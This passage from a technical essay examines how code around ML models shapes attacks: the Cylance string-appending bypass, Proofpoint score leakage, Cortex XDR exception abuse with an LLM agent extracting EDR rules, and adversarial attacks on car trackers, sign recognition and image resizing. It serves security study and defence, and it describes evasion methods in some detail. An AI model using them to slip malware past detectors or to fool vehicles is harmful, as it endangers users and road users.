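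The exception list contained readable names, including that of an online game. Skylight reasoned that Cylance might have first added the game to the list and later retrained the network with the game's files marked as safe. In that case, the network could have learned to treat the game's text as a sign of safety. Skylight bought the game, copied the text from its main program and appended it to the altered Mimikatz file, which raised the file's score from −852 to 999.

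Skylight then removed every piece of text whose hash was missing from the model's table. This cut the addition from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes, and the method worked as well as before. The result supports Skylight's view that the network, rather than the override, was passing the files. Any explanation of why the network scored this game favourably is still a guess.

### How often the bypass worked

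Skylight tried the method on the Center for Internet Security's list of the ten most common pieces of malware for May 2019, and Cylance let all ten through. In a collection of 384 malicious files, Cylance let through 340 (88.54%) when Skylight appended the text several times. Other accounts from that summer give figures between 83% and 85%, perhaps because they count files with only one copy of the text. The figure in Cylance's own tests was 50%.

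The company also objected to the phrase "universal bypass". It said that the technique defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, according to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. Skylight had already run altered malware on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and no other component stopped it, so the attack succeeded against the whole system, at least with the settings Skylight used.

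The gap between 50% and 88% matters less than it seems, because an attacker can test files before sending them. Skylight found that it could write a small program that called Cylance's scoring component without decrypting the model. An attacker with such a program can score files in private, discard the half that fail and send the rest. A lockout doesn't protect against this. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, one of the researchers says the whole job, including writing the blog post, took about a week.

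### The repair, and who was at fault

Skylight gave Cylance no warning before publishing on 18 July, because it regarded its discovery as a "passive bypass" and not a software vulnerability. Loeb (2019) called this irresponsible in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Cylance had a patch ready by 21 July. The patch added parser checks to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score, strengthened the model against features that had gained disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

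Three days is fast for a change to both the model and the code, but the fix did not reach every product at once. On 7 September, Skylight reported that the method still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight could not check this.

CERT/CC expected the patch to stop this particular text and make similar attacks harder for attackers to find, but not to prevent them entirely. In CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". They based this on the network's similarity to image models that researchers had already fooled, and said they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes tampering harder. They advised keeping signatures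 and rules in use alongside the model, and checking files at other points too, such as the mail server.

The essential flaw was in the model, and the exception list made it easier to find. If the network had not overvalued the game's text, the name on the list would have been useless to Skylight. Without the list, Skylight would have had to guess which software the network favoured, but it could have tried text from a hundred popular programs on its private copy of the scorer.

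Much of the fault still lay in the surrounding code. The parser counted text that the program never used. Nothing else checked a file once the network had scored it as safe, so one wrong score was enough to let malware run. A stricter parser would have stopped the simplest version of the attack, though an attacker could then put the text somewhere more plausible.

No parser can stop attackers from adding any number of harmless features to malware, though they can't easily remove the features it needs to work. A designer could respond by never letting text count in a file's favour. The model would then have less evidence that legitimate programs are safe and would probably block more of them, which seems to be the problem that led Cylance to write an exception list.

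### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Skylight got its scores from software on its own machine, whereas Proofpoint, which sells email filtering to companies, put scores in the emails themselves. Its filter recorded the spam model's score in one of each message's headers, the lines of technical information that most readers never look at. Customers' other mail systems could then read the score.

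This flaw received a CVE number, whereas CERT/CC's note on the Cylance bypass lists none. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that anyone who collects the scores can build a "copy-cat" model and use it to write emails that score well. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* links to the researchers' slides from the 2019 DerbyCon hacker conference and to their published code.

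Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) identifies one way for outsiders to obtain the scores. When somebody writes to an address that doesn't exist, the company's mail server may send back a bounce message. If the filter has already processed the email, the bounce can include the header. A sender can thus collect many pairs of emails and scores, (xᵢ, sᵢ), and train a function *g* to make the total error

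Σᵢ ( g(xᵢ) − sᵢ )²

as small as possible. The attacker then tests drafts on *g* and sends only the version that scores best.

A simplified filter shows how much a score gives away. Suppose the filter adds up a fixed weight for each listed word:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xⱼ is 1 if word *j* appears in the email and 0 if it doesn't. An email with none of the words has the score *b*. An email with only word *j* has the score *b* + wⱼ, so one subtraction gives the weight of that word. With 1,000 words on the list, 1,001 emails reveal the entire filter. If the sender learned only whether each email arrived, most of those 1,001 emails would get the same answer and reveal almost nothing. Likewise, when a message scores 90 and the limit is 50, removing a word worth 3 points makes no difference to whether it arrives, but the score shows that the change helped. Real spam models are more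 complicated than this, but an attacker can exploit the same difference.

Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10, for several reasons. The exposed number was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam. The engine that produced it detected only spam, not malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.

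The argument about the newer engine is the most convincing. If each recipient's mail passes through a differently adjusted model, a copy trained on bounces from one address will be poor at predicting how mail to another is scored. This is close to the principle of least common mechanism, since users who share less of the filter also share fewer of its mistakes. The argument about the interim score is weaker, because an attacker only needs a score that usually rises and falls with the one that blocks an email. The published evidence for the copying is good, but the evidence of harm is thin, since neither the CVE entry nor Proofpoint's response gives a figure for how many malicious emails a copy would help to deliver.

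The repair needed no change to the model. Proofpoint recommended that customers have the filter check whether a recipient exists, so that mail to invalid addresses never reaches the server that sends the bounces. Customers could also switch the header off, but they would lose a convenient record of why a message was stopped. A company that wants to keep the record could remove the header only from mail leaving its network, because its own staff need the score and the sender doesn't. Attackers could still test emails on the same filter, but they would have to buy it themselves.

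### An exception that switched off half the rules

Exception lists became a problem again in 2026, in Cortex XDR, a Palo Alto Networks product that relies on rules as well as models. Cortex XDR is endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors what programs do on a computer as well as what their files contain. A typical behaviour rule raises an alarm when a program reads the memory where Windows keeps passwords.

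During a simulated attack for a client, the security company InfoGuard noticed that Palo Alto's Cortex XDR had begun to catch techniques it used to miss. The alerts gave few details, and Palo Alto delivers its rules to each computer in encrypted form, so InfoGuard decrypted the rules. *Decrypting and Abusing Predefined BIOCs in Palo Alto Cortex XDR*, which InfoGuard published in March 2026, reports numerous exceptions written into them. One global exception exempted a program from about half of the behaviour rules if the command that started it contained the name of a certain Windows folder. The program didn't have to be in that folder. Whoever starts a program can write almost anything in the command, so an attacker only had to include the name. InfoGuard could then copy the passwords from memory with a standard tool that Cortex normally blocks.

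This exception list was much weaker than Cylance's because InfoGuard could use the Cortex exception directly, whereas Skylight could not imitate a listed program and used Cylance's list only as a clue. Customers who write their own exceptions also choose what to base them on. Palo Alto Networks' *Add an IOC or BIOC rule exception* lists the options, including a file's hash, name or location, its vendor's name and the text of the command. Some of these are far easier to fake than others.

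| What the exception checks | What an attacker needs | What the check costs the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | The identical file, and a way to misuse it | A new entry for every new version |
| Resemblance across thousands of features (Cylance) | A working program rebuilt to look like the listed one | Tuning, and a list that is hard to review |
| Location of the file | Permission to write to that folder | Control over who can write there |
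| File name or text of the command | The right words | Almost nothing |

The checks at the bottom of the table are probably popular because they keep working when the software changes. An administrator who has just dealt with a hundred false alarms wants an exception that will still work after the next update.

Under the principle of least privilege, an exception should also cover as little as possible, so a program that keeps setting off one rule would be exempt from that rule alone. The global exception in Cortex exempted programs from thousands of rules, most of which had probably never caused trouble for the software the exception was written for.

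An exception list of this kind also lacks the safety that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in a list of people to admit. An EDR product lets a program keep running unless a rule blocks it, and an exception lifts the block. If the exception is too broad, honest users and the administrator notice nothing.

### Seven months to remove an exception

InfoGuard reported the global exception on 28 July 2025. Palo Alto asked for more time than the usual 90 days and, at a meeting on 1 September, said it planned to publish a fix in February 2026. InfoGuard agreed, to protect customers until then. On 24 February, almost seven months after the report, Palo Alto replied that the fix was already out.

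Cylance had changed a model in three days, so a model can sometimes be repaired faster than code. Palo Alto has not said publicly why its work took so long, but one plausible reason is that other people's software depended on the exception. Deleting it overnight could cause Cortex to block the tools that thousands of companies use to install programs, so each affected rule would need testing first. Skylight also published without notice, which put Cylance under pressure that Palo Alto did not face.

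Palo Alto removed all the global exceptions and changed the encryption keys. InfoGuard found that part of the material used to make the old key was still in place, and that most individual rules still had exceptions an attacker could abuse.

In June, Adam Chester of the security company SpecterOps showed how quickly an attacker could find them. *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026) describes how he gave Cortex to an AI agent that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a simple loop, with a tool for examining compiled programs. The agent recovered 9,350 behaviour rules. It also extracted seven machine learning models and built programs to run them in isolation, much as Skylight had done by hand with Cylance's scorer. The model for Windows programs used 22,977 features and added up the results of many decision trees.

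Chester checked samples of the output against a running copy of Cortex. One of the recovered rules, which guards the database where Windows stores password data, had a narrow exception. An ordinary attempt to copy the database triggered the rule, but an attempt worded to fit the exception succeeded with no detection on the machine. Chester had put the other major EDR products through the same process and said the problem was not specific to Palo Alto.

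### Rules that attackers can read

Vendors hide their rules partly to slow attackers down, and until recently this delayed them considerably. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reports that, for five commercial endpoint products, analysis that had taken skilled engineers weeks took days with language models. The lists of exceptions were often readable on the protected computer, in some cases by any user. Some products also saved a file's clean verdict under its location instead of its contents, so an attacker could replace the file and keep the verdict. Under the principle of complete mediation, designers should be wary of saved checks like this.

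Vendors can run the same analysis, with the advantage of having the source code. Elze objects that they are slower to use the results. A vendor has to test a change and release it in stages, which takes weeks or months, while an attacker can use a discovery within days. The seven months at Palo Alto fit this pattern, but the three days at Cylance do not.

InfoGuard asked whether vendors should publish their rules, as Elastic and HarfangLab do. Open rules let customers see what their product ignores, but they also help attackers who lack the skill to decrypt hidden ones. As AI agents make decryption easier, hiding the rules stops fewer attackers, while customers still can't read them. This strengthens the case for publishing, at least for exceptions. An exception based on a file's hash is about as safe in public as in secret, and vendors probably shouldn't ship an exception they would be embarrassed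 to publish.

Elze recommends relying more on controls that work even when the attacker knows the rules. One is to let a computer run only approved programs. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but it also blocks useful programs that nobody has approved yet. Another is to make more decisions away from the protected computer. Chester notes that EDR products already send records of activity to the vendor's servers for analysis, so the vendor may still catch an attacker who avoids every local rule. Attackers can't copy a model that stays on the server, but the computer has to be online, and an attacker may steal a password before the server responds. The vendor also has to limit what the server's replies reveal, since Proofpoint's filter exposed its scores even though attackers had no access to the filter itself.

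## Cars: object tracking and remembered road signs

Cylance's scanner classified each file once, but a car's camera captures the same stop sign dozens of times as the car approaches a junction. Ordinary code combines those sightings into one decision. That code can stop an attacker from hiding a sign, but it can also help an attacker fake one.

### How a car follows an object

Many driving systems work in stages. A detector, which is a learned model, draws a box around each object it finds in a camera frame. A tracker, usually ordinary code, links the boxes from one frame to the next. A planner uses the result to choose a path and a speed, and a controller works the steering and brakes. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common kind of tracker, which keeps a record, called a track, for each object it is following.

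1. Before each new frame, the tracker uses the object's last position and velocity to predict where its box will be.
2. It compares the predictions with the boxes from the detector and pairs the ones that overlap most.
3. It moves each track's position and velocity part of the way towards the new box. Detectors make small errors all the time, so engineers choose how much weight a new box gets.
4. If a box matches no track, the tracker waits until the object has appeared in *H* frames before it starts a new track.
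5. If a track has no matching box for *R* frames, the tracker deletes it.

One recommended setting is an *H* of 0.2 times the frame rate and an *R* of twice the frame rate, or *H* = 6 and *R* = 60 at 30 frames a second. With these values, a reflection that looks like a car for one frame never reaches the planner, and the system keeps tracking a real car when the detector misses it for a second.

The long wait before deletion also protects against attack, because a patterned patch stuck on a car to hide it from the detector has to work in 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues say this requires a success rate above 98%, since failing in just one frame out of 60 gives a rate of 59/60, or 98.3%. If frames were independent, a patch with that rate would still hide the car throughout a given run of 60 frames only (59/60)⁶⁰, or about 36%, of the time. They knew of no attack on detectors that came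 close to 98%.

### Hijacking a track

Jia and colleagues found a much easier attack that uses the correction in step 3. For a few frames, a patch on the target car makes the detector replace the true box with a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the prediction, so the tracker pairs it with the car's existing track and gives that track a false sideways velocity. When the attack stops, the detector finds the car in the right place again, but the track has drifted too far away to match it.

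Both waiting periods now help the attacker. The false track can continue for *R* frames, and the real car has no track until the detector has found it in *H* frames. With the recommended settings, a parked car could seem to pull out into the road for two seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 mph covers about 27 metres. The driving system might brake hard and cause a rear-end crash. A car in front could instead seem to leave the lane and be missing from the tracker's output for a fifth of a second, during which a car at the same speed covers 2.7 metres.

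In tests on 20 short video clips, the method worked nearly every time when it fooled the detector in three consecutive frames. An older attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time with the same three frames. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of attempts, depending on how much weight the tracker gave to new boxes. The code that smooths out the detector's mistakes reduced the number of frames in which the attacker had to fool the detector from 60 to about three.

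These tests used recorded video, and the researchers picked the clips by hand from a random sample of 100. An attack counted as successful if the tracker lost the real object, whether or not a car would have crashed. Later work, including *ControlLoc* (2024) and *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), presents similar attacks for the physical world.

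### Attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

To find out whether a car would crash, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the car's movements change what its camera sees next. Such tests are uncommon. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with 1,125 papers from suitable venues and selected 21 as highly relevant to attacks that make the whole vehicle fail.

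In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs carrying attack patterns from earlier papers. They filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then ran a closed-loop simulation of a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, removing detections at the measured rates. The best attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time on average, yet the car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph, for all five combinations of attack and detector.

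The attacks were least effective at the distances where the car had to detect the sign in time to stop. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the whole system in two ways. They concentrated on the distances from which a car can still stop in time. They also corrected an assumption about how large the sign looks. A sign of real width *L* at distance *D* has an apparent width of

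s = fL / D,

where *f* is the camera's focal length. At a steady speed, the number of frames in which the sign has width *s* is proportional to 1/s², so the camera mostly sees a small sign. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for all sizes equally. With both changes, the share of runs in which the car drove past the stop line rose from zero to about 70% on average.

The original attacks were not always harmless, however. Wang and colleagues also tried tracker settings from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that delete a track after only 6 and 5 missed frames respectively. With Autoware's settings, one of the original attacks made the car run the sign in half of the trials with gentle braking and in none with hard braking. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which at 35 mph is about 36 metres for the gentle braking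 in these tests and 20 metres for the hard braking. A car that brakes gently must therefore recognise the sign from further away, where the attack works better.

An older attack, a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from pedestrian detection, led to collisions in about 47% of runs even before the redesign. The tracker's protection depends heavily on its settings, the brakes and the object, and 60 frames is at the high end of the range.

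### Thirty tests on four commercial cars

Wang also led a test of cars on sale in the United States. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 cars from popular brands. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, giving five functions to attack. The team prepared three published methods for hiding a sign on each of two publicly available detectors and tried them against all five functions, for 30 combinations. They had no access to the cars' own models, so they relied on those models sharing errors with the public detectors.

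The researchers drove each car past each sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, the attack worked every time. The success rate was 2/30, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

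A method's success rate on research models was a poor predictor of its success on the cars. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never worked on the cars. Another, with a published rate of 18.9%, was one of the two that worked every time.

While looking for an explanation, the team found that many cars keep signs in memory after the signs are gone. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past its former position. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

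A car remembers road signs because they can still apply when its camera can't see them. A new speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so the car needs to display it just as the sign leaves the camera's view. A stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks it from view. Because of this memory, an attacker who hides a sign for most of the approach fails if the car recognises it once.

Sign memory can't explain all the failed attacks. The one car that forgot signs withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that two attacks defeated did remember signs. The researchers call memory only a potential major factor. Some attempts may also have failed because the cars' models differ too much from the public ones on which the team prepared the attacks.

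### One success or every success

The effect of sign memory is easy to calculate. Suppose a car has *n* chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each chance with probability *p*, independently of the others. Somebody hiding a real sign must succeed every time:

P(hide) = pⁿ.

Somebody faking a sign fails only if every attempt fails:

P(fake) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Over ten chances, an attacker hiding a sign must succeed every time, so a 90% success rate at each chance gives only a 35% (0.9¹⁰) probability of overall success. An attacker faking a sign needs to succeed only once, so a success rate of just 10% at each chance gives a 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) probability, nearly twice as high.

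Assuming independence exaggerates the difference, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. If all ten chances always had the same result, they would amount to one chance, and the probabilities would return to 90% for hiding and 10% for faking. Real cars fall between these two cases.

Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to build measures that take distance into account. They divided the approach into *n* bands and measured the attack's success *fᵢ* in each. If the detection distance is *d*, the car's speed is *v* and the car needs *t* seconds to memorise a sign, it has *d/vt* chances in all. Spreading those chances evenly over the bands gives

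SysHA = Π fᵢ^(d/nvt) for hiding and

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt) for faking.

When every band has the same success rate, these formulas reduce to the simpler ones above. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding works 3.1% of the time and faking works 96.9% of the time.

One stop-sign attack shows how an average success rate can mislead. When the attacker knew the detector's parameters, the attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It succeeded in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. If the detector gets one chance to see the sign in each of the six distance bands, the attack has to succeed in all of them, and its success rates multiply to less than 1%. The published rate is 6.6% because it is an average over several speeds and memorisation times, some of which give the detector only two or three chances.

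Changing the measure can also reverse which attack looks more effective. One earlier paper presented both a hiding attack and a faking attack. The hiding attack looked about three times as effective when judged frame by frame against a known detector, but with sign memory included, the faking attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%.

All these figures depend on *t*, and the researchers could establish only that it was at most one second. If a sign is visible from 30 metres and the car is travelling at 30 mph, a *t* of one second gives the car about two chances to detect the sign. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on each chance then hides the sign 79% of the time. If *t* is a twentieth of a second, the car has about 45 chances and the same attack almost never works. An outsider can't tell which of these figures applies to a particular car.

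### Why the cars may be easier to fool than they looked

The low speed on the car park roof probably made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. By the team's formula, each car therefore had six times as many chances to recognise the sign as it would at 30 mph. An attack that failed on the roof might work at normal speed, although faster movement could blur the pattern.

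Three runs per combination is also too few to be conclusive. An attack that really worked 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 5% of tests, so three failures don't rule out a dangerous attack. The 6.67% figure is firmer because it comes from 90 runs, but it is an average over particular cars and attacks. The researchers estimated that their results covered at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, although they tested one model from each of four.

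A black-box test also shows only what the car displays, so it can't separate the effect of memory from that of a different detector, image resolution or confidence threshold. It provides little evidence about an attacker who extracts the model from a car and practices on a private copy, as Skylight did with Cylance's scorer. The commercial tests also covered only hiding, which appears from the arithmetic to be the harder attack.

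### Fake signs on real cars

Some of the same researchers later tested attacks that fake a road sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that resemble graffiti or logos but that detectors label as road signs. When they showed the images to 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

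The researchers drove two commercial cars past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of the runs, the cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or a false warning about children crossing. Between runs, they moved each car away and made sure its memory no longer held the last sign, so that they would not count one success twice.

The contrast with 6.67% for hiding is consistent with the arithmetic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sign memory. The posters came from a newer method and fooled a detector in an average of 83.3% of frames in outdoor camera tests, so they might succeed even if the car didn't remember signs.

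Another experiment by Ma and colleagues shows a limit to the rule that one success is enough. In a driving simulator, the new poster made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older kinds of fake stop sign never did. The car detected the older fakes only at short range, too late to affect its driving. One detection may be enough to change a dashboard display, but to make a car brake, an attacker needs the detection to happen early enough for the planner to act.

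### Changing the rule

Requiring more evidence before the car remembers a sign makes it harder to fake a sign but easier to hide a real one. If the car must recognise the sign at at least three of the ten chances instead of one, an attacker who fakes a sign with a 10% success rate at each chance succeeds overall only 7% of the time, down from 65%. But an attacker who hides a real sign with a 90% success rate at each chance succeeds 93% of the time, up from 35%, because the car may recognise the sign twice and still ignore it. Defending against both attacks requires a detector that is harder to fool or another source of evidence.

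| What the code does | Attacker it hinders | Attacker it helps | Cost of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for 6 detections before starting a track | Somebody who fakes an object briefly | Somebody who has hijacked a track, since the real car stays missing longer | More braking for reflections |
| Keeps a track through up to 60 missed frames | Somebody who hides an object | Somebody who has hijacked a track, since the false one lasts longer | Real objects vanish when the detector briefly fails |
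| Remembers a sign until the car passes it | Somebody who hides a sign | Somebody who fakes a sign | The car forgets signs behind lorries |

A designer can at least choose a threshold for each kind of sign. Missing a stop sign may cause a collision at a junction, so the car should need little evidence to remember one. A 5 km/h limit on a motorway is almost certainly false, and obeying it would be dangerous, so the car should need a great deal of evidence before remembering it.

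To apply complete mediation, the car could check a remembered sign again at close range and discard it if the second result doesn't match the first. This would expose a fake sign that works only at a distance, but it would also let an attacker hide a real sign by fooling the detector only at close range.

Thirteen of the 15 best-selling US brands offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them, Wang and colleagues found no indication in websites or manuals that the function used anything except the camera. Checking signs against a map, which a poster can't alter, would expose many fakes, but it would also mean rejecting genuine temporary signs at roadworks or constantly updating the map.

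### A few errors at the wrong moment

Better detection doesn't guarantee safe driving either, because the planner may fail on a detector's rare mistakes. Evtimov and colleagues saw a similar problem when one model passed bad output to another. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, investigated it by leaving out the camera and editing the list of detected vehicles directly. They searched for a set of errors *e* that would

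maximise m(e) subject to r(e) < 0,

where *m* is a standard score for the quality of detection, with 1 for a perfect result, and *r* is negative if the car breaks a driving rule, such as by hitting another vehicle.

The search began by deleting one vehicle from the list completely. If the simulated car crashed into that vehicle, the program shortened the deletion until it was barely long enough to cause the crash. The program then restored detections at random, added small errors in position and angle, and kept any change that raised the score while still causing a crash.

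The search produced crashes for two planners in five traffic situations. In one left turn, the car crashed even though the sequence had 389 correct detections and only one miss, with an average position error of 6 centimetres and a detection score of 0.98. Most of the sequences that led to crashes scored above the 99th percentile of a leading detector's scores on real driving data. The errors clustered around the times when the cars were close together, and some gradually pushed the tracker off course, much as in Jia and colleagues' hijacking.

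A crash like this is unlikely to happen by accident. The researchers had tuned the system so that 100 random samples of ordinary detector errors caused no collision in any situation. When they slightly altered the errors that did cause crashes, the crashes usually disappeared. An attacker would need precise control over what the detector reports, and Sadeghi and colleagues did not try to gain that control with a physical object. But their result means that a manufacturer can't establish safety by testing the detector alone, however high it scores. They recommend adding this kind of worst-case search to ordinary testing, since engineers can use the crashes it finds to identify and correct specific weaknesses in the planner.

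### Driving with a single network

Newer designs combine the stages in an end-to-end driving model, which is trained as a whole to turn camera images and other sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Such a model may have no separate tracker to hijack, but it also has no rule that forces an attacker to fool 60 frames in a row.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop simulation. They blurred the camera images, added ghost objects to them, or added the coloured stripes that electromagnetic interference can cause. The other sensors worked normally. The driving score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13. Blurring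 about two of the 20 frames in each second cut it to 36.

Interfuser generally held up better, which the researchers credit to its safety controller, a piece of code that applies fixed limits to the network's commands. With two blurred frames a second, Interfuser scored 70. But even without an attack, the controller's caution made it drive so slowly, with so many unnecessary stops, that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

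This is weak evidence for the controller, because the two systems differ in other ways and the comparison uses only one route of 1,130 metres. The results also vary a good deal from run to run. In three of the tests with coloured stripes, Interfuser finished the route and scored 100, which was higher than its score without an attack.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares overlapping cameras and consecutive frames. It identified all three attacks perfectly in their test images, but they assumed the attacker doesn't know about it. Defences that ignore adaptive attackers have a poor record, as with Blacklight.

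Other recent results support this, though they measure different things. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a single patch designed to work across many scenes raised the DiffusionDrive planner's rate of dangerous near-collisions from 4.9% to 22.8% in tests on recorded driving logs. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop attacks on driving models that reason in words. Attempts to change the car's path succeeded 72% of the time against Alpamayo1 and 48% against Alpamayo1.5. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) covers the broader class of models that combine vision with language and calls their robustness to physical attacks "unclear".

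An attacker may not need to alter an image. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) placed two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, among simulated cars that cut in or braked suddenly, and both drove notably worse. A fixed rule about following distance would help, but it would leave gaps for other drivers to cut into.

Tests on physical vehicles are still small. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) used robot cars that follow a track at walking pace. A network picks a point on the road ahead, and simple code turns that point into a steering command. The team ran each attack ten times, each time with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack.

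Most of the attacks required the attacker to have already broken into the car's software. Overwriting the network's output before it reached the steering had the largest effect, shifting the steering value by 0.72 on average. Calculating an adversarial example for the live camera image shifted it by 0.42 and slowed the car's computer, which reduced the frame rate by 68.5%. The attack most relevant to outsiders needed no access to the software. It used a projector to draw false lane lines on the ground and shifted the steering by 0.27.

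These figures are weak evidence about road cars, which are faster and usually have more sensors and code between the network and the wheels. In a few runs, the overwritten command was extreme enough to trigger the robot car's built-in safety limits, and the car switched to more cautious driving. Such a limit works whether the bad command comes from a fooled network or an intruder, but it has to allow every turn a real road might require, so an attacker can still use any command within that range.

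## Image resizing: when the model sees a different picture from the user

In many systems that read images, ordinary code alters the picture before the model receives it. A typical image classifier accepts only one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, while a phone photograph may be 4,000 pixels wide, so a line or two of standard library code shrinks the picture first. That code determines which parts of the picture reach the model, and an attacker can exploit it without finding any flaw in the model.

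### Keeping every fourth pixel

Take a row of 12 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The row was light grey, 90 throughout, until an attacker darkened the fourth pixel and the twelfth:

90 90 90 **10** 90 90 90 90 90 90 90 **10**

The simplest way to shrink the row is to keep every fourth pixel and throw away the rest, which leaves

10 90 10.

A person looking at the full row sees light grey with two dark specks, but the model receives a row that is mostly dark. In a whole picture, the same method keeps every fourth pixel of every fourth row. Only one pixel in 16 reaches the model, so the attacker can leave the other 15 unchanged.

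Now suppose the code replaces each group of four pixels with their average. The attacker's row shrinks to

70 90 70,

which is a faint shadow of the intended pattern. To bring one of these averages down to 10, the attacker would have to cut the sum of four pixels from 360 to 40, which means darkening all four. The full-size row would then have a dark patch that anybody could see.

Most software uses a method somewhere between these two. Bilinear interpolation, a common one, takes a weighted average of the four original pixels nearest to each new pixel's position, however much the picture has to shrink. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, hid a shark in a photograph of a sloth that measured 3,744 by 6,660 pixels. Shrinking it to 299 by 299 uses at most 357,604 (4 × 299²) of its 24.9 million pixels, or about 1.4%. That left room for a third picture, the boat from the film *Jaws*,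 which appeared only when the photograph was shrunk to 224 by 224.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given a harmless picture *S* and a target picture *T*, the attacker looks for the change Δ that would

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

The constraint keeps every pixel of the shrunken picture within ε of the target. The optimization problem doesn't involve the model, so the attacker needs to know only the shrinking method and the final size. Even a classifier immune to adversarial examples would not stop the attack, because it would receive a clear picture of a shark and correctly label it a shark.

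### A cheap defence that was off by default

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is not believing*, automated the attack and tried it on several computer vision applications. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) worked out the cause and confirmed it in the popular imaging libraries OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow.

Lohn then tested the attack and the defence on 1,000 pictures, each with another one hidden inside it. Inception, a well-known classifier, normally identified 86.9% of the large pictures. After the attack, it identified 0.2% of them and 86.6% of the hidden ones. Lohn then switched on antialiasing, a library option that averages over many more pixels. With it on, Inception identified 82.1% of the large pictures and only 0.3% of the hidden ones, roughly what guessing would achieve.

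Antialiasing lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about two percentage points because it blurs them slightly. It could also be orders of magnitude slower on large images, which is probably why some libraries left it off. In 2020, TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default. Scikit-image had antialiasing on, and Pillow shrank pictures in several steps, which made the attack harder. Most developers had no reason to think of a resizing option as a security setting. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, every library would have used antialiasing unless a developer who needed the speed turned it off.

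### Hidden instructions and a stolen calendar

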